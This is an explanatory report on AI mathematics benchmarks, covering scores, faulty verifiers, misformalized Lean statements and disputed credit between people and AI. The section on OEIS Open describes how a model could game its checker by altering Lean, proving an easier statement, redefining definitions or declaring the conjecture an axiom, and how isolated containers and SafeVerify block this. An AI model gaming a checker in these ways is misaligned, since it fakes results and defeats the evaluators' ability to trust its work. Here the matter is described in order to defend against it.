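### HorizonMath's results

Nine AI model configurations attempted each problem, usually once. The table gives the results for the five closed models, whose developers do not release the weights.

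| Configuration | Solved, of 113 | Already solved by people, of 10 | Previously unsolved, of 103 | Matched numerically but disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 13 | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol xhigh in Codex | 10 | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 | 5 | 3 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |

The four open-weight models each solved between one and three problems, all from the ten that people had already solved. Wang and colleagues give Sol Max's total as 15 in one passage, but their breakdown by problem and the number of tokens they report per solution both match a total of 13.

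The check for forbidden operations changes both the scores and the ranking. If every numerical match had counted, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have come first with 60 of the 113 problems, and Sol Max would have had 29. With the check, Codex has 10 and Sol Max has 13. Wang and colleagues link the GPT models' many disallowed answers to their attempting more of the problems. Part of the reason may also be that a coding agent can calculate the target and test formulas against it.

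Experts verified all the new results, so these probably include no bad formulas, but the checker may have rejected valid answers. It disallowed 147 numerical matches across eight configurations, and if 5% of those rejections were wrong, it excluded about seven valid answers. Mathematicians could estimate how often it wrongly rejects answers by reading a random sample of the rejections.

Sol Max's six new results are four formulas and two records. One formula is for *I*₀, one is for a constant connected with the Airy function, which describes light near a rainbow, and two are for constants for spherical electromagnetic waves. One record lowers an upper bound on how fast Ramsey numbers grow. The Ramsey number *R*(*k*, *k*) is the smallest number of people among whom there must be *k* who all know one another or *k* who are all strangers. Mathematicians had shown that it grows no faster than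 about 3.7992 to the power *k*, and the new result reduces 3.7992 to 3.6961.

The other record is for overlapping 128 thin triangles of fixed slopes so that they cover as little area as possible. GPT-5.4 Pro reduced the area from 0.1148, a record set in 2025 by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, to 0.1091, about 5% less. Its answer was a program that starts from a few arrangements and shifts the triangles, keeping each shift that reduces the area. The record is real, but it came from a fairly ordinary search. HorizonMath is supposed to leave out problems that such searches can solve, but nobody can be sure that a problem resists them until someone has tried hard enough.

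GPT-5.4 Pro found the formula for *I*₀ and both records before Sol Max did. If those answers were public before OpenAI finished training Sol, Sol may have learned them in training, and only the other three results would clearly be its own. None of the six results is for a problem at HorizonMath's highest difficulty level, where a solution would be a major breakthrough.

AI agents searched the literature for problems that HorizonMath could use, and human experts narrowed the list. This is much cheaper than commissioning problems from mathematicians, but an open question in a paper may be open only because nobody has spent much time on it.

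### Choosing problems that have resisted mathematicians

FrontierMath: Open Problems, from Epoch AI, consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced a pilot set of 14 in January 2026, and the benchmark grew to 50 in July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of mathematicians Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik decides whether they are interesting enough. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers of significance. The examples here are from the pilot.

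| Tier | What a solution would mean | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | It would settle a question at least ten years old that two independent teams have worked on | A general construction for certain Ramsey numbers |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were this good | A family of surfaces with any desired number of singular points |
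| Major advance | A typical researcher in a broad field, such as number theory, would take note | A polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the group M23 |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any field would want to know about it | A method for deciding whether a knot can be undone by passing the string through itself once |

No human has solved these problems, so there is no human score. The contributors to the pilot instead guessed how long the best-placed mathematician, working full time, would need to have a 50% chance of solving each one. Their guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks for some problems to 3–10 years for others. The contributors warned that these numbers might be no better than noise, so the guesses are much weaker evidence than the working times METR recorded for its software tasks.

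The need for a verifier also limits which problems can be used. A program can confirm that a particular object has the right properties, but not that every possible object has them. Romik, in his commentary for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The benchmark would suit a disproof of it but not a proof. Epoch AI decided against requiring formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step, partly because it wanted to test mathematical ability separately from skill at writing such proofs.

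### Testing a verifier without a solution

Each problem has its own verifier, which Epoch AI tests on variants of the problem with known solutions. The variants also help test the AI systems, because a system that solves one has understood the instructions and the answer format. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the variants but made little progress on the open problems.

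Testing a verifier on known solutions shows that it accepts the kinds of answer its author expected. This shows little about whether it will accept an unexpected kind, which an open problem may well require. The verifier may also wrongly accept something easier than the mathematician had in mind.

The first problem that AI solved in the pilot, which Will Brian and Paul Larson posed in a 2019 paper, illustrates how much a verifier can check. It concerns hypergraphs, collections of points grouped into sets that may overlap. For each whole number *n*, the aim is to build a hypergraph with as many points as possible in which no instance of a certain pattern is larger than *n*. The best known construction gives 43 points when *n* is 15, so a better one must give at least 44.

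Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* requires a program that works for every *n* and improves on the known construction by a constant factor. For values of *n* up to 100, the program must finish within ten minutes on an ordinary laptop. A verifier can run the program only for particular values. In January, Epoch AI said that for problems like this it generally chooses values that have no known construction and are too large for a blind search to succeed. A program that succeeds on all of them very probably contains a general method, but only a proof can rule out a failure at some other value.

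Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price were the first to get a solution to the Ramsey hypergraph problem from GPT-5.4 Pro, and that Brian confirmed it. The project *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* has since written up the result in Lean. High Learning Rate's *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline* (2026) reports that Epoch AI marked another problem, on the 2-adic absolute Galois group, as solved once David Roe and David Turturean had written a full proof.

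Epoch AI also tried to find out which model was the first able to solve the hypergraph problem. It gave several models four attempts each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each succeeded twice and Claude Opus 4.6 once, while three other models, including the earlier GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, failed every time. Four attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time still has a 32% chance of failing all four.

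An AI company with its own copy of a verifier can make far more attempts than that. Anyone can buy access from Epoch AI, and in July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer. If a verifier wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000, a company that submits 10,000 independent bad answers has a 63% chance of having at least one accepted. Epoch AI therefore adds a solution to its published total only after a mathematician has confirmed it, and buyers must report any success.

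### Why there is no percentage score

Epoch AI retires a problem once someone has solved it, because later systems could look up the solution. A model released in December is therefore tested on a different and probably harder set of problems than one released in June, so Epoch AI does not give each system a percentage. The benchmark can show whether any AI system has yet solved a problem of a given significance.

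A percentage would also be hard to interpret because some of the problems have no solution. Epoch AI estimates, from rough guesses about each problem, that the unsolvable share is very likely at least 10% and probably below 40%. In a set of 50, that would leave 30 to 45 solvable problems, for a maximum score of 60% to 90%. A system that solved 30 might have solved all the solvable problems or only two-thirds of them.

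Retiring solved problems increases the share of unsolvable ones over time. If 10 of the 50 are unsolvable, they make up 20% of the set at first. After AI systems have solved 30 of the others, those 10 make up half of the 20 that remain. New solutions would become rarer even if AI kept improving at the same rate. Litt expects a burst of solutions followed by a lull, and notes that nobody will ever know when the benchmark is saturated.

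Epoch AI could have lowered the share of unsolvable problems by accepting only those that almost certainly have solutions, but this would have excluded some of the most important problems, where opinion is divided. It did exclude problems that mathematicians agree have no solution, such as finding an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. For the pilot, it aimed for problems that the contributor thought were at least 80% likely to be solvable, though contributors were often very unsure.

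No verifier can check a proof that the object a problem asks for does not exist. If someone produces such a proof, Epoch AI will wait for mathematicians to accept it, then mark the problem as solved if AI did most of the work. The ceiling of 60% to 90% therefore applies only to solutions that a verifier can accept, and AI might settle a larger share of the problems.

Even without a percentage, a fixed list has an advantage over a collection of successes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes its list as a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics, and anyone can look up which problems on it are still unsolved. By contrast, on 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to at least 372 long-standing problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given its agents, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). That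 is roughly 9%, but OpenAI did not say which problems its agents had failed to solve, so nobody outside the company can tell whether those were the important ones.

### Faulty verifiers and problems that turned out not to matter

Epoch AI's change log for the benchmark is a useful record of what can go wrong. On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers would not detect correct solutions reliably enough. One was the knot problem, the pilot's example of a breakthrough. The other required a surface with many singular points. Epoch AI had changed that problem's prompt a month earlier because the verifier could not yet handle one of the methods the prompt described.

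In September, Epoch AI removed a problem that asked for a counterexample to a conjecture in algebra, because it was no longer confident that there was one small enough for the verifier to check. None of these faults would have been visible in the scores. An AI system could have correctly solved the surface problem and still received a zero.

Epoch AI also removed two problems because they were not important enough. In March it decided that a solution to one of them would not be publishable in its own right, and in July it dropped the hypergraph problem for falling below its minimum standard. The hypergraph problem would also fail the current ten-year rule, because it comes from a 2019 paper.

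AI had produced solutions to both problems. If evaluators reassess only the problems that AI solves, they may downgrade some of those but none of the unsolved ones, and AI will seem to be achieving less than it is. Epoch AI states that its decision on the hypergraph problem did not depend on what the AI solution contained. This is more believable because it made the decision on the day it expanded the benchmark, when it was holding other problems to the same standard. But Brian had called the solution exciting and planned to publish it, so the problem interested at least one specialist. A designer can avoid suspicion of this bias by fixing the standard in advance and applying it to every problem on the same date.

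### Disputed credit between people and AI

At first, Epoch AI counted a problem as solved by AI only if the system had done the work by itself or had clearly supplied the core ideas. In August, two difficult cases came up a day apart.

On 11 August, Epoch AI marked the M23 problem as solved by humans. The team that solved it had used AI, and one member said it would be practically impossible to separate the AI's reasoning from the team's. On 12 August, Epoch AI provisionally marked another problem as solved by AI after an Anthropic researcher credited the result to three people and Claude.

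The second problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Since 2005, this had been the smallest size for which nobody knew whether such a grid exists. A computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

The verifier can confirm that a grid is correct, but not who thought of it. To establish who did, Epoch AI relies heavily on what the authors report, and they may have reasons to overstate or understate the AI's contribution. An AI company benefits when its model gets the credit, while an academic's career depends more on their own ideas.

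On 16 September Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve autonomously. It applied the label to several existing solutions, and suggests counting them as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. This means the number of problems "solved by AI" can rise without any new problems being solved, so totals from before and after that date may not be comparable.

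The label still leaves out how much computing power a solution took. In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita guesses that the order-668 result needed some mix of new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing and software that kept the model working towards an exact answer. Epoch AI warned in January that a company might solve a problem with a month of supercomputer time and less mathematical insight than anyone expected. Readers would need to know the search method, how much computing power was available and the number of failed attempts to tell these cases apart.

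On 31 July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted three problems solved by AI. The change log has since added M23 and the Hadamard matrix, for a total of at least five solutions by AI, people or both, though the July count may include the hypergraph problem that Epoch AI removed that day. Five would be 10% of a 50-problem set, but between 11% and 17% of the problems that can be solved.

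## Using open conjectures and formal proofs

Most open problems in mathematics ask for a general proof, which a custom verifier cannot check. A benchmark can still include many of these problems if it requires the AI system to write a formal proof in a language such as Lean. The designer supplies the conjecture, and nobody needs to know beforehand whether it is true.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for stating and proving theorems. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, takes three lines:

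```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n = p + q := by
  sorry
```

Here `h` and `he` are the assumptions that the natural number *n* is above 2 and even. The second line is the claim that *n* is the sum of two primes, *p* and *q*. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for the proof, which the solver has to supply. Definitions such as `Even` and `Prime` come from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

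Lean's kernel is the small program that checks whether each step of a finished proof follows from Lean's axioms or from earlier steps. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. The result doesn't depend on how long the proof is, who wrote it or whether any person understands it.

In OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős, a system succeeds by proving either the conjecture or its negation, so false conjectures are still solvable. *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) lists an example, a 2013 conjecture by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun about the numbers 2ᵏ − k, which begin 1, 2, 5, 12. Divided by 3, these leave remainders of 1, 2, 2 and 0, so it takes four terms to produce every possible remainder. Sun conjectured that for any divisor *n*, the number of terms needed is less than 2(*p* − 1), where *p* is the *n*th prime. For *n* = 3 that limit is 8.

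An AI model proved that the conjecture fails at *n* = 550,172. Under the conjecture, the number of terms would be below 17,135,926, but the remainder 63,945 first appears at term 17,135,927 or later. The attempt cost $56. The task would have been impossible if the benchmark had accepted only proofs of the conjecture.

A conjecture is still unsolvable if it is independent of Lean's axioms, meaning that neither it nor its negation can be proved from them. The classic example in standard set theory is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Nobody can reliably identify such conjectures in advance, but mathematicians know of few natural examples in elementary number theory, where most of the OEIS Open conjectures belong. Independent conjectures are probably much rarer in OEIS Open than unsolvable problems are in FrontierMath: Open Problems.

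Some problems require a number as the answer instead of a yes or no. Lean can check that the number is correct, but not that the solver has expressed it in a useful way. A solver asked for the smallest number with some property could answer "the smallest number with that property" and prove it correct. The prove-or-disprove rule avoids this because the statement already contains the answer to test.

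### How OEIS Open works

OEIS Open is an Epoch AI benchmark from August 2026. Its conjectures come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database whose contributors record sequences of whole numbers and unproven claims about them. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, had already prepared the conjectures for AlphaProof Nexus, a proof-searching system from Google DeepMind:

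1. They collected 2,649 open conjectures from the encyclopedia.
2. They asked Google's Gemini model to choose 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous and suitable for automated proof.
3. An AI agent based on Gemini translated the 500 into Lean.
4. They dropped eight for technical reasons, which left 492.

Adamczewski tested general-purpose models on these statements without changing them. Each model had a command line, a text editor and a tool that showed how much time and money it had left. It could also use Lean, Mathlib and other mathematical software, but not the internet. It made one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $50 and 72 hours. For a random subset of 100 conjectures, called OEIS Open Lite, the spending limit was $200.

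A model that controls the computer it works on could try to alter Lean instead of proving the conjecture. OEIS Open therefore divides each attempt among three containers, which are isolated environments with no network access:

- **Working.** The model writes its proof here. It can change anything in this container, but only the text of the proof leaves it.
- **Compiling.** A clean copy of Lean turns the text into a compiled file. This happens in its own container because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles.
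- **Scoring.** A proof checker called SafeVerify compares the compiled file with the benchmark's own copy of the conjecture.

SafeVerify requires the submission to prove exactly the original statement, with the original definitions, so a model can't prove something similar but easier, or redefine "prime" to make the conjecture trivial. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms, since a model could otherwise declare the conjecture to be an axiom. It also runs the whole proof through a fresh kernel, in case the submission bypassed the kernel when it compiled.

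The benchmark still depends on the kernel, SafeVerify and the containers. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau et al., 2026), which describes Google DeepMind's library of 7,559 Lean statements, mentions an exploit that Lean's developers have since fixed. Further bugs are likely, but everyone who uses Lean relies on the same kernel, so someone is more likely to find a bug in it than in a verifier written for a single problem.

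### Results and the effect of spending

| System | Conjectures | Limit per conjecture | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | $50 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 492 | $50 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 492 | $50 | 22% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 | Similar cost | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | $200 | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | $200 | 43% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | $200 | 29% |

Claude Opus 4.8's score of 30% represents 147 solved conjectures. Adamczewski then rechecked its submissions with Comparator, a proof checker from the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. Comparator did not confirm the solutions to five conjectures, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, but it accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because SafeVerify ran out of computing resources. This changed the total to 144, or 29%. None of the seven disagreements between the checkers came from a mistake in the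 model's mathematics.

AlphaProof Nexus solved 44 conjectures, less than a third of Opus 4.8's total, even though its method is far more elaborate, with many AI agents revising a shared pool of partial proofs. Adamczewski takes this as a sign that models may do better with simple tools. But AlphaProof Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out two to three months before GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so the newer models may explain some of the gap. The tests on OEIS Open Lite are better evidence for his view, because they changed the agent and kept the models the same. Neither a more complex agent nor access to 476,000 mathematics papers improved the scores, though an improvement of a few points would be hard to detect with only 100 conjectures.

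Spending more money did help. Each tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures solved by roughly ten percentage points:

$$s(x) \approx s(x_0) + 10\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)$$

Here *s*(*x*) is the percentage solved with a limit of *x* dollars per conjecture, and *x*₀ is a limit for which the score is known. Raising the limit from $50 to $200 should add about 6 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was run on both tests, gained 7 points. So about 6 points of the 14-point difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are likely to come from the higher limit, and the rest from the newer model or the particular 100 conjectures used.

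If the trend continued, Fable 5 would need about $2,000 per conjecture to reach 54%, or nearly $1 million for the full set. This estimate is rough because Adamczewski derived the curve from how much each successful attempt had cost by the time it succeeded, and a model told it has $2,000 may work differently from one told it has $200.

The cost per solved conjecture also depends on whether one counts failed attempts. Opus 4.8's successful attempts cost $10 each on average. If all 345 failed attempts had used their full $50 budget, the total would be about $18,700, or $127 for each conjecture solved. The true figure is probably not far below that, because most failed attempts used their whole budget.

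### FrontierMath Erdős

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of mathematical problems, some now central to their fields and others almost forgotten. Thomas Bloom, one of the editors of FrontierMath: Open Problems, catalogues them on a website, which listed 652 as unsolved in August 2026. For FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released that September, Bloom chose the problems he considered most difficult and interesting. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom require that each solution, if a person had found it, would at least deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

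The selection gave 68 Lean conjectures from 65 numbered problems. The difference matters for one problem, Hadwiger–Nelson, which asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, unless it depends on the choice of axioms, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number. A proof that the answer is 5 would settle all three conjectures and could add more than 4 points to a system's score.

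Each of five models made one attempt at every conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

One of Astra's solutions was a proof about the primes that divide sums of pairs of numbers. For the set 1, 2, 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and three primes divide at least one of them: 2, 3 and 5. Erdős asked for a proof that as a set gets larger, the number of such primes must grow faster than the logarithm of the set's size. Astra's strongest proof shows that it grows at least as fast as a multiple of the square root of the set's size. The other solution disproved a conjecture about infinite networks.

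The official score leaves out a third success, Astra's disproof of problem 1, which Epoch AI removed after finding that it had cost $405, above the $300 limit. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI had calculated its spending from the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, and attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had really cost $545 to $572.

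Problem 1 shows why formal proofs can settle questions that custom verifiers cannot. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of *n* numbers, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for every fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number falls below that fraction of 2ⁿ. A custom verifier could check any one set, but a single set rules out only some fractions, and the disproof has to rule out all of them.

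Astra solved two conjectures and the other models solved none, which is weak evidence that Astra is better. If Astra and one of the others were equally likely to solve any conjecture, Astra would still produce both solutions about a quarter of the time. Epoch AI's further attempts strengthen this evidence. Counting all attempts, Astra solved one conjecture six times out of six and the other four times out of four, each time for less than $300. A model of equal ability would almost certainly have solved them too.

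With larger budgets and varied agents, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, including problem 1. These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining conjectures, all failed.

Outside groups have since solved many more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts every problem that anyone has solved, with or without AI, and the total was 17 of 68 (25%) on 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The 25% isn't comparable with Astra's 3%, because it combines the work of different systems and people, with no common limit on spending.

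### How the choice of problems sets the score

Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of OEIS Open Lite with $200 per conjecture, but none of the Erdős conjectures with $300. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43% of the first set and none of the second. The main difference between the benchmarks was the choice of problems. Both used Lean and accepted disproofs. They used different agents and proof checkers, but changing these had made little difference on OEIS Open.

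Gemini had instructions to avoid famous conjectures, while Bloom looked for those that had attracted the most interest. In OEIS Open, 47% of the conjectures concern sequences whose entries list no links or references. Sun proposed 37% of them. Adamczewski thinks most have received little attention.

Fable 5 would have scored about 22% on a benchmark that took half its problems from each source. A designer could produce almost any score up to 44% for the same model by changing the proportions. "AI can solve 44% of open conjectures" is therefore meaningless without a description of how the conjectures were chosen.

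The success rate also depends on how problems are counted. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had formalized by then, and it solved nine, or 2.5%. Those nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. For one of the other three, the system settled only a variant of the main question.

OEIS Open is better for comparing models, because scores between 20% and 45% leave room for other models to score higher or lower. FrontierMath Erdős is a better test of whether AI can solve problems that mathematicians care about, though most models currently score zero on it.

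### When the Lean statement is wrong

The kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the Lean statement. If that statement does not say what the mathematician meant, it is a misformalization, and even a correct proof of it may be worthless.

Firsching and colleagues have corrected 291 of them. One definition in their library was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as *x*² + *x* + 1. Lean gives every polynomial an infinite list of coefficients, with zeros after the highest power. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition. The corrected version applies only to coefficients up to the highest power.

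Of the errors, 35% came from peculiarities of Lean, such as its rule that 2 − 3 equals 0 in the natural numbers. Another 48% were other misstatements of the original problem, often a missing assumption or a confusion of "for every" with "there is". In a few cases, the published problem itself was flawed. Erdős problem 728, for example, had a trivial answer as written because the source had omitted a condition.

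An audit of 100 statements from the library, none of them open problems, found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals. Three were weaker than intended, so a model might get credit for an easier result. The other four could not be proved as written, so a model could score at most 96% on a test that accepts only proofs.

On a benchmark that also accepts disproofs, statements of this last kind may have the opposite effect. If a missing assumption makes a conjecture false in some trivial case, the model can use that case to disprove it and score a success. Misformalizations are therefore likely to raise scores on OEIS Open, though probably not by much, because its conjectures mostly use whole numbers and simple operations, which leave less room for error. Reviewers also read all 44 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus solved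 and found no misformalizations.

Adamczewski argues that these errors are unlikely to favour one model over another. That is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but not of the claim that Opus 4.8 resolved 147 open conjectures, since nobody has compared all 147 Lean statements with the originals. Someone should make that comparison, and could start with the conjectures that were cheapest to solve, because faulty statements are often easy to solve. Firsching and colleagues already inspect every reported solution to an open conjecture in their library. They also run a proof-searching system on the unsolved statements, and most of the statements it solves are misformalized.

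FrontierMath Erdős takes 50 of its 68 statements from that library. AI wrote the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warned that errors might remain and said the team was looking for further expert review.

If a statement exists before anyone has a solution, the solver also can't adjust it to fit the proof. When OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, its formal proof used the library's existing statement with only technical changes.

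### Mathematical skill and skill with Lean

A model may find a correct argument and still score nothing because it cannot write the argument in Lean. Formalizing a proof can take far more work than writing it in ordinary mathematics. An OpenAI model's solution to Erdős's unit distance problem took 18 pages, while the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The original proof could cite a deep theorem in a sentence, but Mathlib didn't contain that theorem, so the Lean version had to include a full proof of it.

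Results on the 100 audited statements give an idea of how much practical skill with Lean matters. Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% of them when it wrote each proof without tools, and 68% when it could run Lean and correct its mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 26.5% to 62%. Each model's mathematical knowledge was the same in both conditions, so much of the gain probably came from fixing errors in the code. But the tools also let the models test ideas by calculation, so the gain does not reflect skill with Lean alone.

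Lean also limits which mathematics a benchmark can cover. To state a conjecture, the designer must find the necessary definitions in Mathlib or write them. Google DeepMind's library has 4,689 statements in number theory and only 180 in algebraic geometry. Some of that imbalance comes from Mathlib's gaps and some from contributors' fondness for Erdős problems. Success on these benchmarks is weak evidence of ability in fields they barely include.

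The prove-or-disprove rule also gives no credit for some valuable results. If a model showed that a conjecture would imply a solution to a famous unsolved problem, mathematicians might consider that the most anyone could establish about the conjecture for now, but both benchmarks would count it as a failure.

### Solved problems in training data

An open problem protects against memorized answers only until someone publishes a solution. The first models tested on FrontierMath Erdős could not have learned the solutions in training. According to Epoch AI, the latest published training cutoff among the models it had evaluated by 29 October was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems.

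For later models, Epoch AI can exclude the problems solved before the model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This is fair, but it discards information. Excluding the 17 solved problems would leave 51 and remove both of Astra's official successes, so Astra would score zero, the same as the four models it beat. As in Open Problems, the remaining problems are also likely to be harder.

A problem listed as open may also have been solved already. Firsching and colleagues drew a fixed random sample of 100 open statements from their library, and contributors later marked 17 as solved, including three whose answers they had found already in the literature. A model that "solves" such a problem may have read the solution, and the kernel cannot detect this. Designers therefore need to search the literature when choosing problems, and again more thoroughly for each problem a model solves.

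### Lean or a custom verifier

Epoch AI uses Lean for OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős but not for FrontierMath: Open Problems. Answers in the first two are usually general proofs, and people would have to read every submission if the proofs were written in ordinary mathematical prose. Lean lets Epoch AI use one automatic checker for every problem and so test many models on many conjectures.

Epoch AI avoided Lean in Open Problems partly to measure mathematical ability separately from skill with Lean, since nobody can predict how much work formalizing an undiscovered solution will take. It also wanted to include problems that are hard to state in Lean today, and it worried that AI systems might exploit obscure bugs in Lean, which is still being developed.

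The first two reasons are strong when the answer is an object that a program can check directly. A system that finds a Hadamard matrix of order 668 has already done the interesting part, and requiring a Lean proof as well would mostly test its programming ability.

The worry about bugs is less convincing, because custom verifiers have them too. Early experience with OpenAI's October release also favours Lean. The company withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, and thezvi's blog post *New Math from OpenAI* reports that none of the three had a Lean proof.

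## Judging answers that no one can check in full

A custom verifier can check only answers that a program can test, and Lean can check only formal proofs. Many valuable answers are neither. For example, an argument in theoretical physics may be fifty pages of ordinary prose, with no final result that a program can check. If it is also too difficult for its usual referees, nobody can certify that it is correct.

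An answer that no one can check in full may still be easy to prove wrong. A reader who can't follow the whole argument can often tell whether line 12 follows from line 11, or whether a proposed counterexample is valid. A benchmark can therefore have AI models search for errors and ask people to judge only the errors the models report.

### Evidence that an answer is wrong

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, turned this idea into a full grading method. They list four conditions, any of which can stop an ordinary benchmark from measuring progress:

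- People can't reliably write questions that are hard enough for the best models.
- There is no ground truth, because people can't verify an answer even when a model proposes one.
- People can't evaluate a whole answer.
- People can't judge difficulty, because they can't tell a hard question from an ambiguous or impossible one.

The method depends on witnesses, which are specific pieces of evidence that an answer is wrong, such as a counterexample, a failed test, an algebra error or two contradictory lines. A judge must be able to check a witness by reading only a short excerpt of the answer. Marro and colleagues don't define exactly how short, but suggest that the judge's work might grow with the logarithm of the answer's length. For a proof of 1,000 steps, that could mean reading about ten steps.

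This method suits mathematics and programming because most errors in them can be shown with specific evidence, such as a counterexample. It doesn't suit creative writing, or claims that some object exists when no example is given, since refuting such a claim could mean ruling out every candidate.

The verifier, usually a person, has a fixed amount of time for each objection and can uphold it, reject it or leave it unresolved. As long as the verifier never upholds a false objection, an upheld objection proves that the answer is wrong. If no objection is upheld, this shows only that these critics raised none that this verifier could confirm in the time allowed. Marro and colleagues call such an answer "critique-resilient" and count it as correct.

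They give three reasons for not relying on formal proofs. Two are sound: many tasks are hard to formalize, and the formal statement may be wrong. The third is that people would have to trust the AI system whenever its formal proof was too long to read. This is mistaken, because people would only have to trust Lean's kernel, which checks the proof. A Lean proof, where one exists, is much stronger evidence that an answer is correct than the fact that the answer has survived criticism.

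### One question through the protocol

Suppose model A has to write a number theory question. It writes, "What is the largest amount of postage that you can't make exactly with stamps worth 5, 8 and 11 pence?" and proposes the answer 17.

The other models first try to find fault with the question and A's answer. Model B objects that the question doesn't say whether one may use several stamps of the same value. The objection is valid because with only one stamp of each value, nobody can make more than 24 pence, so there is no largest impossible amount. The protocol discards the question and A tries again, for up to five attempts in all. A's second version allows any number of each stamp, and both the question and its answer pass. This stage is meant to stop A from setting questions that are impossible or that it can't answer itself.

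B now answers 14, on the grounds that 15 through 19 are all possible and that adding 5s produces every larger amount. If B had given up, A would have won.

A must accept B's answer or object to it. It objects that 17 is impossible. Using an 11 leaves 6. Without an 11, using zero, one or two 8s leaves 17, 9 or 1. None of these four remainders is a multiple of 5, so 5s can't make up the rest. A judge can confirm this in a few seconds without answering the question itself.

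A and B may then debate the objection for up to five turns each, and either can concede. Debate as a way of judging AI goes back to 2018, when Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems by having them argue against each other in front of a human judge. Here, A and B debate a single objection to clarify it.

Finally, all the models except A and B vote. If they all agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise, a person reads the objection, the evidence and the debate, and rules on that one claim. If the person can't decide, the attempt doesn't count. In this example, the objection is plainly right, and A wins.

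The rules can also produce the wrong winner. If A had objected that 19 was impossible, the judges would have rejected the objection, because 8 + 11 = 19. B would then have won with a wrong answer, since the judges rule only on the error A names. A correct answer can also lose if A persuades the judges that it leaves out too many steps to check.

### The trial with eight models

Marro and colleagues tested eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 branches of mathematics. The four strongest models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale) produced a valid question in every branch, while GPT-3.5 produced only 8. Of the 352 questions, 271 were valid. Each valid question was attempted by the seven models that hadn't written it, for a total of 1,897 attempts.

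| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The model gave no answer | 78 |
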